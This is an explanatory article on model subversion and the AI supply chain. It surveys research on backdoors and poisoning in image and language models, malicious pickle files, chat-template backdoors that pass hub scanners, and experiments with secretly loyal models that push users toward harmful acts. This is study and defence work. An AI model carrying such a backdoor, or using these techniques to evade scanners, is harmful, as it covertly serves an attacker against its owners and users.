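# Academic warnings about model subversion and the security community's turn to AI supply-chain attacks

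## What is a subverted model, and where in the supply chain can it be corrupted?

Model subversion is the secret alteration of an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it serves an attacker while appearing to work normally for its owner. Academic researchers have demonstrated it since at least 2017, when the paper BadNets showed how to plant hidden behaviour in an image classifier. For years most security teams treated it as a matter of academic interest. That changed between about 2023 and 2026, as organisations built more of their systems on models that others had trained, and model subversion became part of a wider concern with the AI supply chain. This supply chain is everything made by others that a finished AI system depends on, including data, models, software packages and the websites that distribute them.

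### How models are made and passed on

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down the rules that emerge. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a paper from the industry security coalition CoSAI, contrasts models with traditional applications, which keep sensitive information at specific memory locations. A model's knowledge is spread across all its weights, so an inspector has no single place to look for it.

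Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task. The model's weights are stored in grids of numbers called matrices. Khilar explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) that if W_ref is one matrix in the original model and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is exactly what fine-tuning changed. Most of that difference serves the ordinary task, but if someone has also trained in a hidden behaviour, the difference contains that too. An adapter, often made by a method called LoRA, is a small file that holds a compact change of this kind, which a user applies on top of the original model.

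An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People share these models on hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it hosts more than 1.8 million models. The copy a user downloads often does not come from the original developer. Developers usually release weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantise them (store each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on a smaller machine) and republish the result. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit chain of trust, in which people treat a high download count as evidence of safety.

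### Sabotage, subversion and three grades of it

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from secret changes, distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion embeds malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. Sabotage is easier to notice because a damaged model scores worse on ordinary benchmarks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that monitoring standard performance metrics usually exposes attacks that degrade a whole model.

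Banerjee and Aarne sort subversion into three grades. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's positions. Because the slant appears throughout the model's answers, evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. They may still disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and the slant is harder to remove than to find.

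The next type is the basic backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The trigger can be a word, a feature of an image, or a situation. One of the report's examples is a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities when the context suggests it is working on US government software. Backdoors are already feasible, and they can stay inactive throughout an evaluation.

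The most serious form of subversion is a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness and agency for this. They thought it differed from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, since both might be installed the same way. Lamerton and Roger (2026) created a more limited version in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, at three sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to encourage users towards extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician. The models did so only under narrow conditions and otherwise acted as normal assistants, which makes them closer to an elaborate backdoor than to a sophisticated secret loyalty. According to *A research agenda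 for secret loyalties*, it is still an open question whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when to act.

### What a backdoor does, stated exactly

Let f₀ be a clean model and f a backdoored one. Write x for an ordinary input, x + t for the same input with the trigger t inserted, and y* for the output the attacker wants. An ideal backdoor satisfies two conditions:

- f(x) = f₀(x) for every ordinary input x
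- f(x + t) = y* for every input that carries the trigger

Real backdoors only approximate this, and researchers use two measures of how closely they do so. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the backdoored model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. The attacker needs both to be high, since an owner would soon notice if the model did badly on ordinary inputs. In Khilar's small test models, a working backdoor had an attack success rate near 100 per cent, and a stealthy one left clean accuracy unchanged at about 88 per cent. NIST notes that the trigger must also be rare in normal use, or users will set it off by accident and grow suspicious.

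Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found that a backdoor's trigger and its poisoned weights each have little effect alone. They gave articles with and without the trigger to clean and poisoned versions of a language model that sorted news, and recorded how far the model's internal scores moved from the true category towards the attacker's. Across three attacks, the trigger alone moved the scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points, the poisoned weights alone by at most 2.9, and the two together by 15 to 27. An examiner who has the model but not the trigger therefore has little evidence of the backdoor.

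Accuracy testing can miss a subverted model. In an invented example, an insurer downloads a model that sorts claims into "pay" and "refer to a person". The clean version is right on 92 per cent of claims. An attacker has altered the insurer's copy so that it pays any claim containing an odd three-word phrase, which appears by chance in one genuine claim in a million. The insurer tests the model on 10,000 past claims. There is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them contains the phrase, and if none does, the altered model scores the same 92 per cent as the clean one. If one claim does contain it, the measured accuracy shifts by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to investigate. The attacker then submits 50 fraudulent claims with the phrase and the model pays 49 of them, an attack success rate of 98 per cent.

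A bigger test set is a poor remedy, because the insurer would need roughly 690,000 claims for an even chance of including the phrase once. Guessing the trigger is even less practical. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and Khilar puts a typical vocabulary at about fifty thousand. A trigger of only three tokens then has 125 trillion possible forms, and a tester trying a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Smarter searches exist, but testers using them still start without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

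### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

A trained model has to be saved to a file before anyone can share it, and the format determines whether that file can contain a program as well as numbers.

Pickle is the general-purpose format for saving objects in Python, the main programming language of machine learning. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Opening the file runs these instructions, which can import and call almost any Python function. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a comparison of 15 model formats, traces the danger to this design, which blurs the line between data and code. Warnings about untrusted pickles date back to at least 2011, but Kellas and colleagues still found pickle models in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025.

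Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only the values of the weights. It cannot call a function, and independent auditors have examined it. But as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, it also cannot save the model's architecture, the state of an unfinished training run or custom objects, so some developers still have reason to use pickle.

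GGUF dates from August 2023 and is the usual format for quantised language models on personal machines. Debian's copy of the specification requires a single file with all the information needed to load the model, so the file contains descriptive metadata as well as the weights. It can also hold a LoRA adapter. Fogel and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories by April 2026.

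### Four places where corruption can sit

Someone who downloads and runs a model takes in several things at once, and an attacker can tamper with any of them.

| Place | What the attacker alters | When it takes effect | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages | The libraries and programs that load and run models | On installation or use | Control of the computer |
| Load-time code | Instructions inside the model file | When someone opens the model | Control of the computer |
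| Chat template and configuration | The script and settings shipped with the weights | Each time the model prepares a reply | Control of the model's output |
| Weights | The learned numbers themselves | Each time the model computes a reply | Control of the model's output |

Only tampering with the template or the weights can subvert a model directly. But if the subverted model has permission to run commands or edit files, the attacker also gains some access to the computer.

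A model's weights need a program to load them, and that program relies on many smaller software packages. Attackers target these packages with familiar methods, such as publishing a malicious package whose name is one typo away from that of a popular one. Conventional malware scanners are most useful here because the threat is ordinary code, but they mostly compare files with signatures of known malicious code, so they can miss new code. A legitimate package may also contain a flaw that a corrupted model file exploits. In 2024 a researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, processed chat templates so unsafely that a template could run commands on the user's machine. The maintainers fixed the flaw.

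Some model files can run malicious code when they are loaded. The main risk is the pickle format, and attackers have uploaded malicious pickles to Hugging Face. A component of the machine-learning library Keras can also be made to run arbitrary code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Hugging Face scans every file with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, according to its *Malware Scanning* page, but ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page describes a separate scan that lists the functions a pickle would import and highlights suspicious ones, using lists of safe and unsafe imports that the company maintains on a best-effort basis.

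Such lists can miss malicious models and flag harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious test models that got past two leading pickle scanners. They also found that Hugging Face's scanner had marked a harmless language model with over a million downloads as suspicious. They had to read the source code of the library behind the model to confirm that it was safe. A stricter approach is to use a loader that permits only a short list of approved functions. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4 per cent contained at least one model that the standard loader of this type would not open.

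**The chat template and configuration.** A language model reads its input as one continuous text, with no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The chat template is a short script that assembles this text before each reply and marks which parts come from the user, the assistant and the operator. In a GGUF file, it sits in the metadata beside the weights. Most users assume it only handles formatting, but it can contain conditions and insert text of its own. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can act as a backdoor without any change to the developer's weights. The two equations above then hold for the package as a whole, but an inspection of the weights would find nothing wrong.

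To test Hugging Face's defences, the researchers uploaded several such files and later removed them. The scans, which included malware signatures, checks for unsafe loading and tools from two outside security firms, flagged none of them. The scanners were working properly, but they look for code that attacks the computer, and the altered template was plain text that used only standard features of the template language. A person could open the template and read it, which isn't possible with the weights.

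An attacker can corrupt a model's weights by controlling part of the training data (data poisoning) or the weights themselves (model poisoning). NIST uses "poisoning" for any interference with a model during training. Banerjee and Aarne regard data as the main route. Poisoning the public text used in pre-training requires no access to the developer, but the attacker cannot be sure that the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The datasets used for later fine-tuning are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. The insider can study the filters and tailor the data to them.

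Banerjee and Aarne rate direct tampering with weights a lower priority because it leaves traces. Weights set to zero are easy to notice, and random noise causes a sudden jump in error when a developer compares the model with snapshots saved during training. They worry more about a swap, in which someone replaces the genuine weights with a poisoned set trained elsewhere. The traces help a developer guarding its own model, but they help much less when someone downloads a copy re-uploaded by a stranger. That person has no training log for comparison, and the traces come from tampering that damages a model, whereas a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

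A conventional scanner has nothing to match in malicious weights, which are numbers among billions of others and contain no code or signature. The one partial exception is ordinary malware hidden in the weights, which NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from cyber security agencies in eight countries, lists as a separate risk. The attacker scatters pieces of a conventional program through the file, where antivirus software may not look, and something else must reassemble and run them. A safe format such as safetensors prevents code from running when the file opens, but it does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

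## How did researchers first show that a model could be corrupted on purpose?

Programmers knew that a planted flaw could survive inspection long before anyone worried about model weights. Ken Thompson gave the classic demonstration in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture when he accepted the Turing Award, a major prize in computing. He explained how he had hidden a back door in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs.

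The compiler was itself written in C, the language it translated, so programmers used each version to build the next. Thompson changed the source so that whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. He compiled this version once, installed the resulting binary and deleted both changes from the source. The source was now clean, but every compiler built from it still contained both changes and added the password to the login program.

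Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an older operating system. Attackers later used it too. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists viruses that spread through the Delphi compiler in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. An anniversary article, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), describes the subject of Thompson's lecture as supply chain security, a term not yet in use at the time.

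### Poisoning before deep learning

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, the machine learning theorists Kearns and Li asked how much bad data a learning algorithm can tolerate. They were thinking of faulty teachers and unreliable communication equipment rather than hackers, but they assumed the errors could be as harmful as possible. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β and supplied by an adversary with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answer and the current state of the learning algorithm.

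The learner has to find a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of cases. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any kind of rule, no algorithm can guarantee this unless

β < ε / (1 + ε)

The proof uses two candidate rules that disagree only about two rare kinds of example, u and w. Under rule 1, u is positive and w is negative, and under rule 2 the reverse holds. Suppose rule 1 is true and the learner asks for positive examples. It receives a genuine u with probability (1 − β)ε and a w inserted by the adversary with probability β. If rule 2 is true, these probabilities swap. They are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), so the data then look identical under both rules and the learner can only guess which is true.

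For 90 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is about 9 per cent of bad examples. Neither more data nor a faster computer raises that limit. Accidental errors are much less harmful. Angluin and Laird had already shown that some classes of rule can still be learned when nearly half the labels are wrong at random. Theorists still work with the malicious model. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare it with a harsher model in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.

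By the 2000s, security products such as spam filters and intrusion detectors were learning from data that outsiders could influence. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, classified attacks on such systems, mainly by what the attacker controls, and set out a range of defences. In a causative attack, such as data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system. Chung and Mok had already attacked Autograph, a program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic, and got it to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic (cited in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017).

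Statistical spam filters were even easier for attackers to reach, because they learn from messages that anyone can send. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a popular filter of this type, useless. They also demonstrated a focused attack, which stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. This was closer to later backdoors, because the attacker chose what the filter would get wrong.

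Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how much damage a single training example could do. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, whose position depends on the training examples nearest to it. Their attacker adds one example, x_c, with a false label, and adjusts it to maximise the classifier's loss on a separate set of test examples:

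L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

Here f is the classifier trained on the poisoned data, f(x_k) is its score for test example k, and y_k is the example's true class, +1 or −1. A test example adds nothing to the sum if the classifier puts it well on the correct side of the boundary. The attacker starts with a mislabelled copy of a real example, calculates which small change would raise L fastest, makes that change, updates the classifier and repeats.

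Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they illustrate, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Simply mislabelling an image did much less harm. The training set was tiny, however, and the attacker knew everything in it. The researchers called such complete knowledge generally unrealistic, but suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

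Most of this early work was about sabotage, which ordinary testing had a good chance of revealing. The idea of a hidden function inside a neural network already existed. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 journal article by Geigel called "Neural network trojan". In 2017, several groups showed at about the same time how to plant such functions in the deep networks that companies were starting to use.

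### BadNets and the model supply chain

In *BadNets: Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, at New York University, began by noting that training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors. People therefore rented computing power, paid someone else to do the training, or started from an existing model. The researchers took the term "supply chain" from physical products and considered two ways a customer might receive a bad model.

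In the outsourced training attack, the customer sends a trainer the training data and the network's design, and the trainer returns the weights. The customer doesn't fully trust the trainer, so the customer tests the model on data kept back from the trainer and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy. A dishonest trainer can add training examples, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand, but cannot see the test data or alter the network's design.

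The transfer learning attack targets people who download a model from a public collection and adapt it to their own task. They usually keep the early layers, which pick out general features such as edges and shapes, and retrain the last few. The attacker has no part in this retraining. The attack succeeds only if the backdoor survives it and the adapted model still does well on the user's ordinary data.

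An attacker who could change a network's design could build a backdoor from two networks, one to perform the intended task and one to detect the trigger, with an extra layer to choose between their outputs. A customer who had specified the design would notice the additions, so Gu and colleagues asked whether a network of the original design could learn to do both jobs.

They started with handwritten digits, using a standard small network that was 99.5 per cent accurate. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger, such as a single bright pixel, to the corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. They tried all 90 pairings of a real digit with a false label. On clean images the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the uncorrupted network's, and on triggered images the attack failed at most 0.09 per cent of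 the time. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99 per cent of images, and the average error on clean images was slightly lower than the uncorrupted network's (0.48 per cent against 0.50). The attack still succeeded when poisoned images made up only 10 per cent of the training set.

The traffic-sign experiment was closer to a real use. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US roads to train a leading object-detection network to find stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger, a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, was meant to make the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

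| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (%) | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The averages for the yellow square and the flower would have reassured most customers, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by between 4 and 12 points, and a careful tester might have asked why. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work as a physical object as well as an edit to a digital image.

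They trained another version to give a random wrong answer whenever it saw the yellow square. Its accuracy was 86.4 per cent on clean signs and 1.3 per cent on signs with the square. They found three groups of neurons in its last image-processing layer that were active only when the square was present. They used these groups in the next experiment.

For the transfer learning attack, Gu and colleagues acted as a customer who downloads the corrupted US network and adapts it to sort Swedish traffic signs into five classes. They kept the image-processing layers and retrained the rest from scratch on clean Swedish images. The new network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of one adapted from an uncorrupted US network. With the yellow square present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the other network.

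The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop in accuracy, 25 per cent, from a stronger version of the attack. In this version, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the three groups of neurons before releasing the US network. Multiplying them by 20 reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent. The customer could therefore have noticed the difference if they had an uncorrupted network for comparison.

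The backdoor that survived was also cruder than the original. The attacker had not trained the Swedish network's new categories, so the trigger made the network fail without steering it towards a chosen answer. In the terms used earlier, this was sabotage on demand rather than full subversion. Still, a customer who used only their own clean data ended up with a network that a stranger could disrupt with a yellow square. Gu and colleagues didn't test what happens when a customer retrains every layer.

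To find out whether an attacker could get a deliberately corrupted network to customers, researchers examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models. It listed 39 models. Each model's page linked to its weights, often on another server, and usually gave a SHA1 hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Caffe's own download script checked the hash correctly, but people who downloaded the weights by hand might not check it.

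An attacker could edit the list of models, which was a wiki, to add a backdoored model or redirect an existing entry, and supply a matching hash. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights and replace them, or swap the file during download if the connection was unencrypted. In these last two cases the hash would no longer match, but Gu and colleagues found evidence that users might not notice. The hash for one model, Network in Network, did not match its file. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The owner had probably updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 model pages had no hash. Because other tools could convert Caffe models into the formats of TensorFlow, Keras and several more frameworks, a bad model could also have spread well beyond Caffe's users.

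### Poisoning without access to the model

The dishonest trainer in BadNets controls the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who might be a member of a data-collection team able to slip a few pictures into the training set of a face-recognition system, perhaps one that controls office doors. This attacker knows nothing about the model's design or weights and cannot see the rest of the training data.

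They ran their main tests on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they took one photograph of a face and added five slightly noisy copies to the training set under someone else's name. In all ten trials, each with a different photograph, the trained model identified the photograph and 20 new noisy versions of it as the other person. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 97.50 and 97.85 per cent, compared with 97.83 per cent for a model trained without the added images. Because all the versions came from the same photograph, the test did not show that the attacker could walk up to a camera and be identified as the other person from any angle.

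A more flexible attack used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them would pass as the target. Chen and colleagues edited purple sunglasses onto pictures of various people and labelled them all with the target's name. With 57 such pictures in the training set, the attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The success rate was still above 90 per cent when they made the glasses so faint in the training pictures that a person would have trouble seeing them. But it depended heavily on the glasses. With large, faint, black-framed glasses, 57 pictures gave a success rate of only 7.25 per cent. They needed 577 pictures to pass 90 per cent with every pair they tried.

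Real glasses worked less reliably than edited ones. Five friends of the researchers each posed at five angles in real sunglasses and reading glasses. For two of them, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for the sunglasses to work in every photograph. For the other three, the sunglasses still failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned pictures. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned pictures, each of the five could fool the system from at least one angle, which may be enough for an intruder who can make several attempts.

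Fifty-seven pictures are fewer than one in 10,000 of the whole dataset, but they are easier to find if someone knows where to look. The average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so 57 more would be roughly a tenth of the images under the target's name, and they would show other people's faces. A reviewer who checked that folder would probably notice. The attack relies on nobody doing so, which is a fair assumption for a collection of this size.

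Chen and colleagues tried three simple defences. Counting the images for each person didn't help, because the numbers were already very uneven. Discarding the 5 per cent of images furthest from the average removed none of the poisoned ones in the two attacks they checked. They also took a model whose earlier layers had been trained on clean data elsewhere and trained only its last layer on the poisoned set. This made some attacks much harder. The attack using faint purple sunglasses needed about ten times as many poisoned images, but the five-copy attack still worked every time.

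### Corrupting a finished model

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which Purdue University had issued as a technical report in 2017, considered an attacker with no access to a model's original training. The attacker downloads a model that someone else has trained and published, adds a backdoor and republishes it. This is difficult because developers often release a model without its training data. When Liu and colleagues simply trained a face-recognition model further on other public pictures that carried a trigger, the backdoor worked on only 36 per cent of the original images, because the model had already learned those faces too well.

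They used the model itself to make up for the missing data. The attacker chooses the shape and position of the trigger, and a program works out its exact pixels by finding a pattern that strongly activates a particular neuron in the network. The program also generates a substitute image for each person the model can recognize, adjusting an average face until the model identifies it as that person with high confidence. Most of these images look nothing like the real people, but they can replace real photos in training. The attacker then retrains the later layers on the substitutes, both with and without the trigger, so that the model keeps its old abilities and learns to respond to the trigger.

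Liu and colleagues applied this to five models. The first four recognised faces, spoken numbers, ages and the attitude of a sentence, respectively, and the fifth steered a car in a simulator. The attack reduced the first four models' accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 3.5 percentage points. It succeeded at least 95.5 per cent of the time on the face, speech and age models, and about 90 per cent of the time on the sentence model, whose trigger was a sequence of five words. That was an early sign that backdoors would also work on text, years before large language models became the main concern. In the simulator, a roadside billboard made the car turn right and leave the track.

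The researchers ran the whole attack on a laptop. According to the abstract, it takes minutes to hours, which is true of four of the models. For the face-recognition model, generating the substitute images alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. That is still much less than the weeks or months of the original training. The attack was less effective when the trigger was harder to see. In one comparison on the face model, the success rate on the original images was 98.8 per cent with an opaque trigger and 36.2 per cent with one that was 70 per cent transparent.

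Liu and colleagues also considered how an attacker might get people to choose the corrupted copy. While adding backdoors to two well-known image classifiers, they trained the models on the same public dataset that people would use to compare them. The corrupted versions scored 2.7 and 0.3 points higher than the originals. The gain came only from training on that dataset, but a user comparing scores might well have preferred the corrupted versions. The researchers did not upload them, for ethical reasons.

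Their backdoor partly survived adaptation to a new task, much as the one in BadNets had. They retrained the last two layers of the corrupted age model to recognise gender instead. The retrained model was 76.2 per cent accurate on normal pictures and 56.0 per cent on triggered ones, not far above guessing. A model adapted from the clean original scored 74.8 per cent on the same triggered pictures.

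*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), from a separate group at the University of Maryland, described a similar danger from a vendor that sells trained networks. Together, these papers covered most of the people who handle a model before its user does: whoever collects the data, whoever trains the model, and whoever passes on the finished file.

### What the researchers asked practitioners to do

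Gu and colleagues gave the most practical advice, most of it from ordinary software security. They recommended getting pre-trained models from trusted sources, over connections that guarantee nobody has altered the file on the way. They also recommended that model collections require digital signatures, which let a user confirm who released a file and that it has not changed since. These measures would have addressed the weaknesses the researchers found in the Caffe Model Zoo. They would not protect against a dishonest trainer, who can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one, so users would still face Thompson's question of whom to trust.

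The other request was for ways to examine the model itself. Gu and colleagues suggested looking for parts of a network that stay inactive throughout testing, though they expected detection to be difficult. Liu, Ma and colleagues proposed studying a model's mistakes, because a corrupted model should give the attacker's chosen answer unusually often when it is wrong. In their conference slides, they pointed out that people had downloaded Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition model, more than 16,000 times in two months, and that no mechanism yet existed for validating a neural network. Chen and colleagues left better defences to future work. Other researchers soon took this up. By 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues had proposed in *Neural Cleanse* a way to identify backdoors and reduce their effect.

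## What changed when the models became language models?

In BadNets, a backdoor partly survived when a customer retrained a classifier's later layers for a new task. Language models made this kind of adaptation normal. Training a model on billions of words cost more than most organisations could afford, so they downloaded one that had already learned the general patterns of a language and fine-tuned it for their own task. If a backdoor could survive fine-tuning, one poisoned model could affect many products.

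### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested this on BERT, a widely used language model of the time. Their attacker publishes poisoned weights θ. The victim fine-tunes all of them, an operation the researchers write as FT, and ends up with the model FT(θ). The attacker never touches this final model and doesn't know the victim's training settings, but wants two things from it:

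- L_P(FT(θ)) should be as small as possible, where L_P is the model's error in giving the attacker's answer on triggered text.
- On ordinary text, FT(θ) should do about as well as a model fine-tuned from clean weights.

The triggers were rare words, which seldom appear in fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning barely changes how the model treats them. The three tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, detecting toxic comments and detecting spam. The attacker wanted text containing a trigger to pass as positive, harmless or genuine. In some tests the attacker had the victim's fine-tuning data, and in others only similar data from elsewhere. The table gives results for the strongest version of the attack. The scores on clean text are accuracy for reviews and F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, for the other two tasks.

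| Task | Data the attacker had | Attack success rate (%) | Poisoned model's score on clean text | Clean model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The victim's | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Film reviews | Similar | 100 | 92.2–92.4 | 92.9 |
| Toxic comments | The victim's | 100 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic comments | Similar | 96.7–100 | 80.7–80.9 | 80.2 |
| Spam | The victim's | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
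| Spam | Similar | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

On the first two tasks the attacker kept control of the answer even after the victim had retrained every weight, which BadNets had not shown. The spam attack was much weaker, and when the attacker had only similar data, it damaged the model so badly that any user would have noticed. Kurita and colleagues suspected that a trigger has trouble overriding the obvious signs of spam in these messages. When the victim used larger training steps and smaller batches of examples, the attack success rate on film reviews fell to between 50 and 63 per cent, although a clean model also lost two points of accuracy with those settings.

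In another test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies. The poisoned model rated every negative review that contained one of these names as positive, and its accuracy on clean text was still 92 per cent. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't have to add anything to the text, because people write about companies anyway.

The researchers also tried a defence that inserted each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and counted how often it changed the model's answer. The trigger words stood out clearly in the review and toxicity models but less clearly in the spam model. The researchers expected triggers of several words to need a more sophisticated defence. They recommended checking the hashes of downloaded weights, but noted that a matching hash is only as trustworthy as whoever published it.

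### Poisoned code suggestions

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on code completion tools, which suggest how to continue a line as a programmer types. These tools learn from public code, so anyone who publishes code may contribute to their training. The victim always supplies the trigger by doing something ordinary, such as choosing an encryption mode, and the attacker wants the tool to suggest an insecure option at that moment.

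The researchers trained two completion models on 2,800 popular code repositories, one using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other using Pythia, a design that Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor. They added poisoned files to the training data, at least 800 for each attack, and trained the models again. Before poisoning, the GPT-2 model never gave an insecure encryption mode as its top suggestion, and afterwards it always did. An obsolete version of a security protocol was the top suggestion 90.5 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent, and weak settings for password-based encryption rose from 0.6 to 77.4 per cent. A single model carried all three backdoors, and its accuracy on other code barely changed. Pythia was harder to poison. The insecure encryption mode never became its top suggestion, and the obsolete protocol did so about 40 per cent of the time.

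An attacker could also target one victim, because the files in a repository often share a distinctive comment or module name. When Schuster and colleagues altered GPT-2's weights, the model suggested the insecure encryption mode first in 73.6 per cent of test files from the targeted repositories and 0.3 per cent of other files. Someone testing it on code from outside those repositories would have been unlikely to notice the attack. Poisoning only the training data was less precise, and the corresponding figures were 49.5 and 22 per cent.

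The researchers did not attack a commercial product or measure how often programmers accept bad suggestions. Some programmers plausibly would accept them, because a poisoned suggestion would look like ordinary carelessness. A reviewer of the paper noticed that two of the three real projects in the case studies already contained cryptographic mistakes.

Two methods for finding poisoned training files worked badly, even when the researchers gave the defender examples of the attacker's files. The methods wrongly flagged 18 to 90 per cent of clean files, depending on the attack. Another defence removes the least active parts of the model and then fine-tunes it on clean data. In nearly all cases, this stopped the GPT-2 model from ranking the insecure choices first, but it lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.9 on Pythia. The defender also needs a supply of code known to be clean.

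### Could an outsider reach the training data?

By 2023, hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption and found two ways an attacker could do it.

One attack targeted collections of captioned images, such as LAION-400M, which had about 400 million entries. These collections contain captions and web addresses but not the images, so each user must download the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains for each of ten collections, served no images from them and logged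 the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

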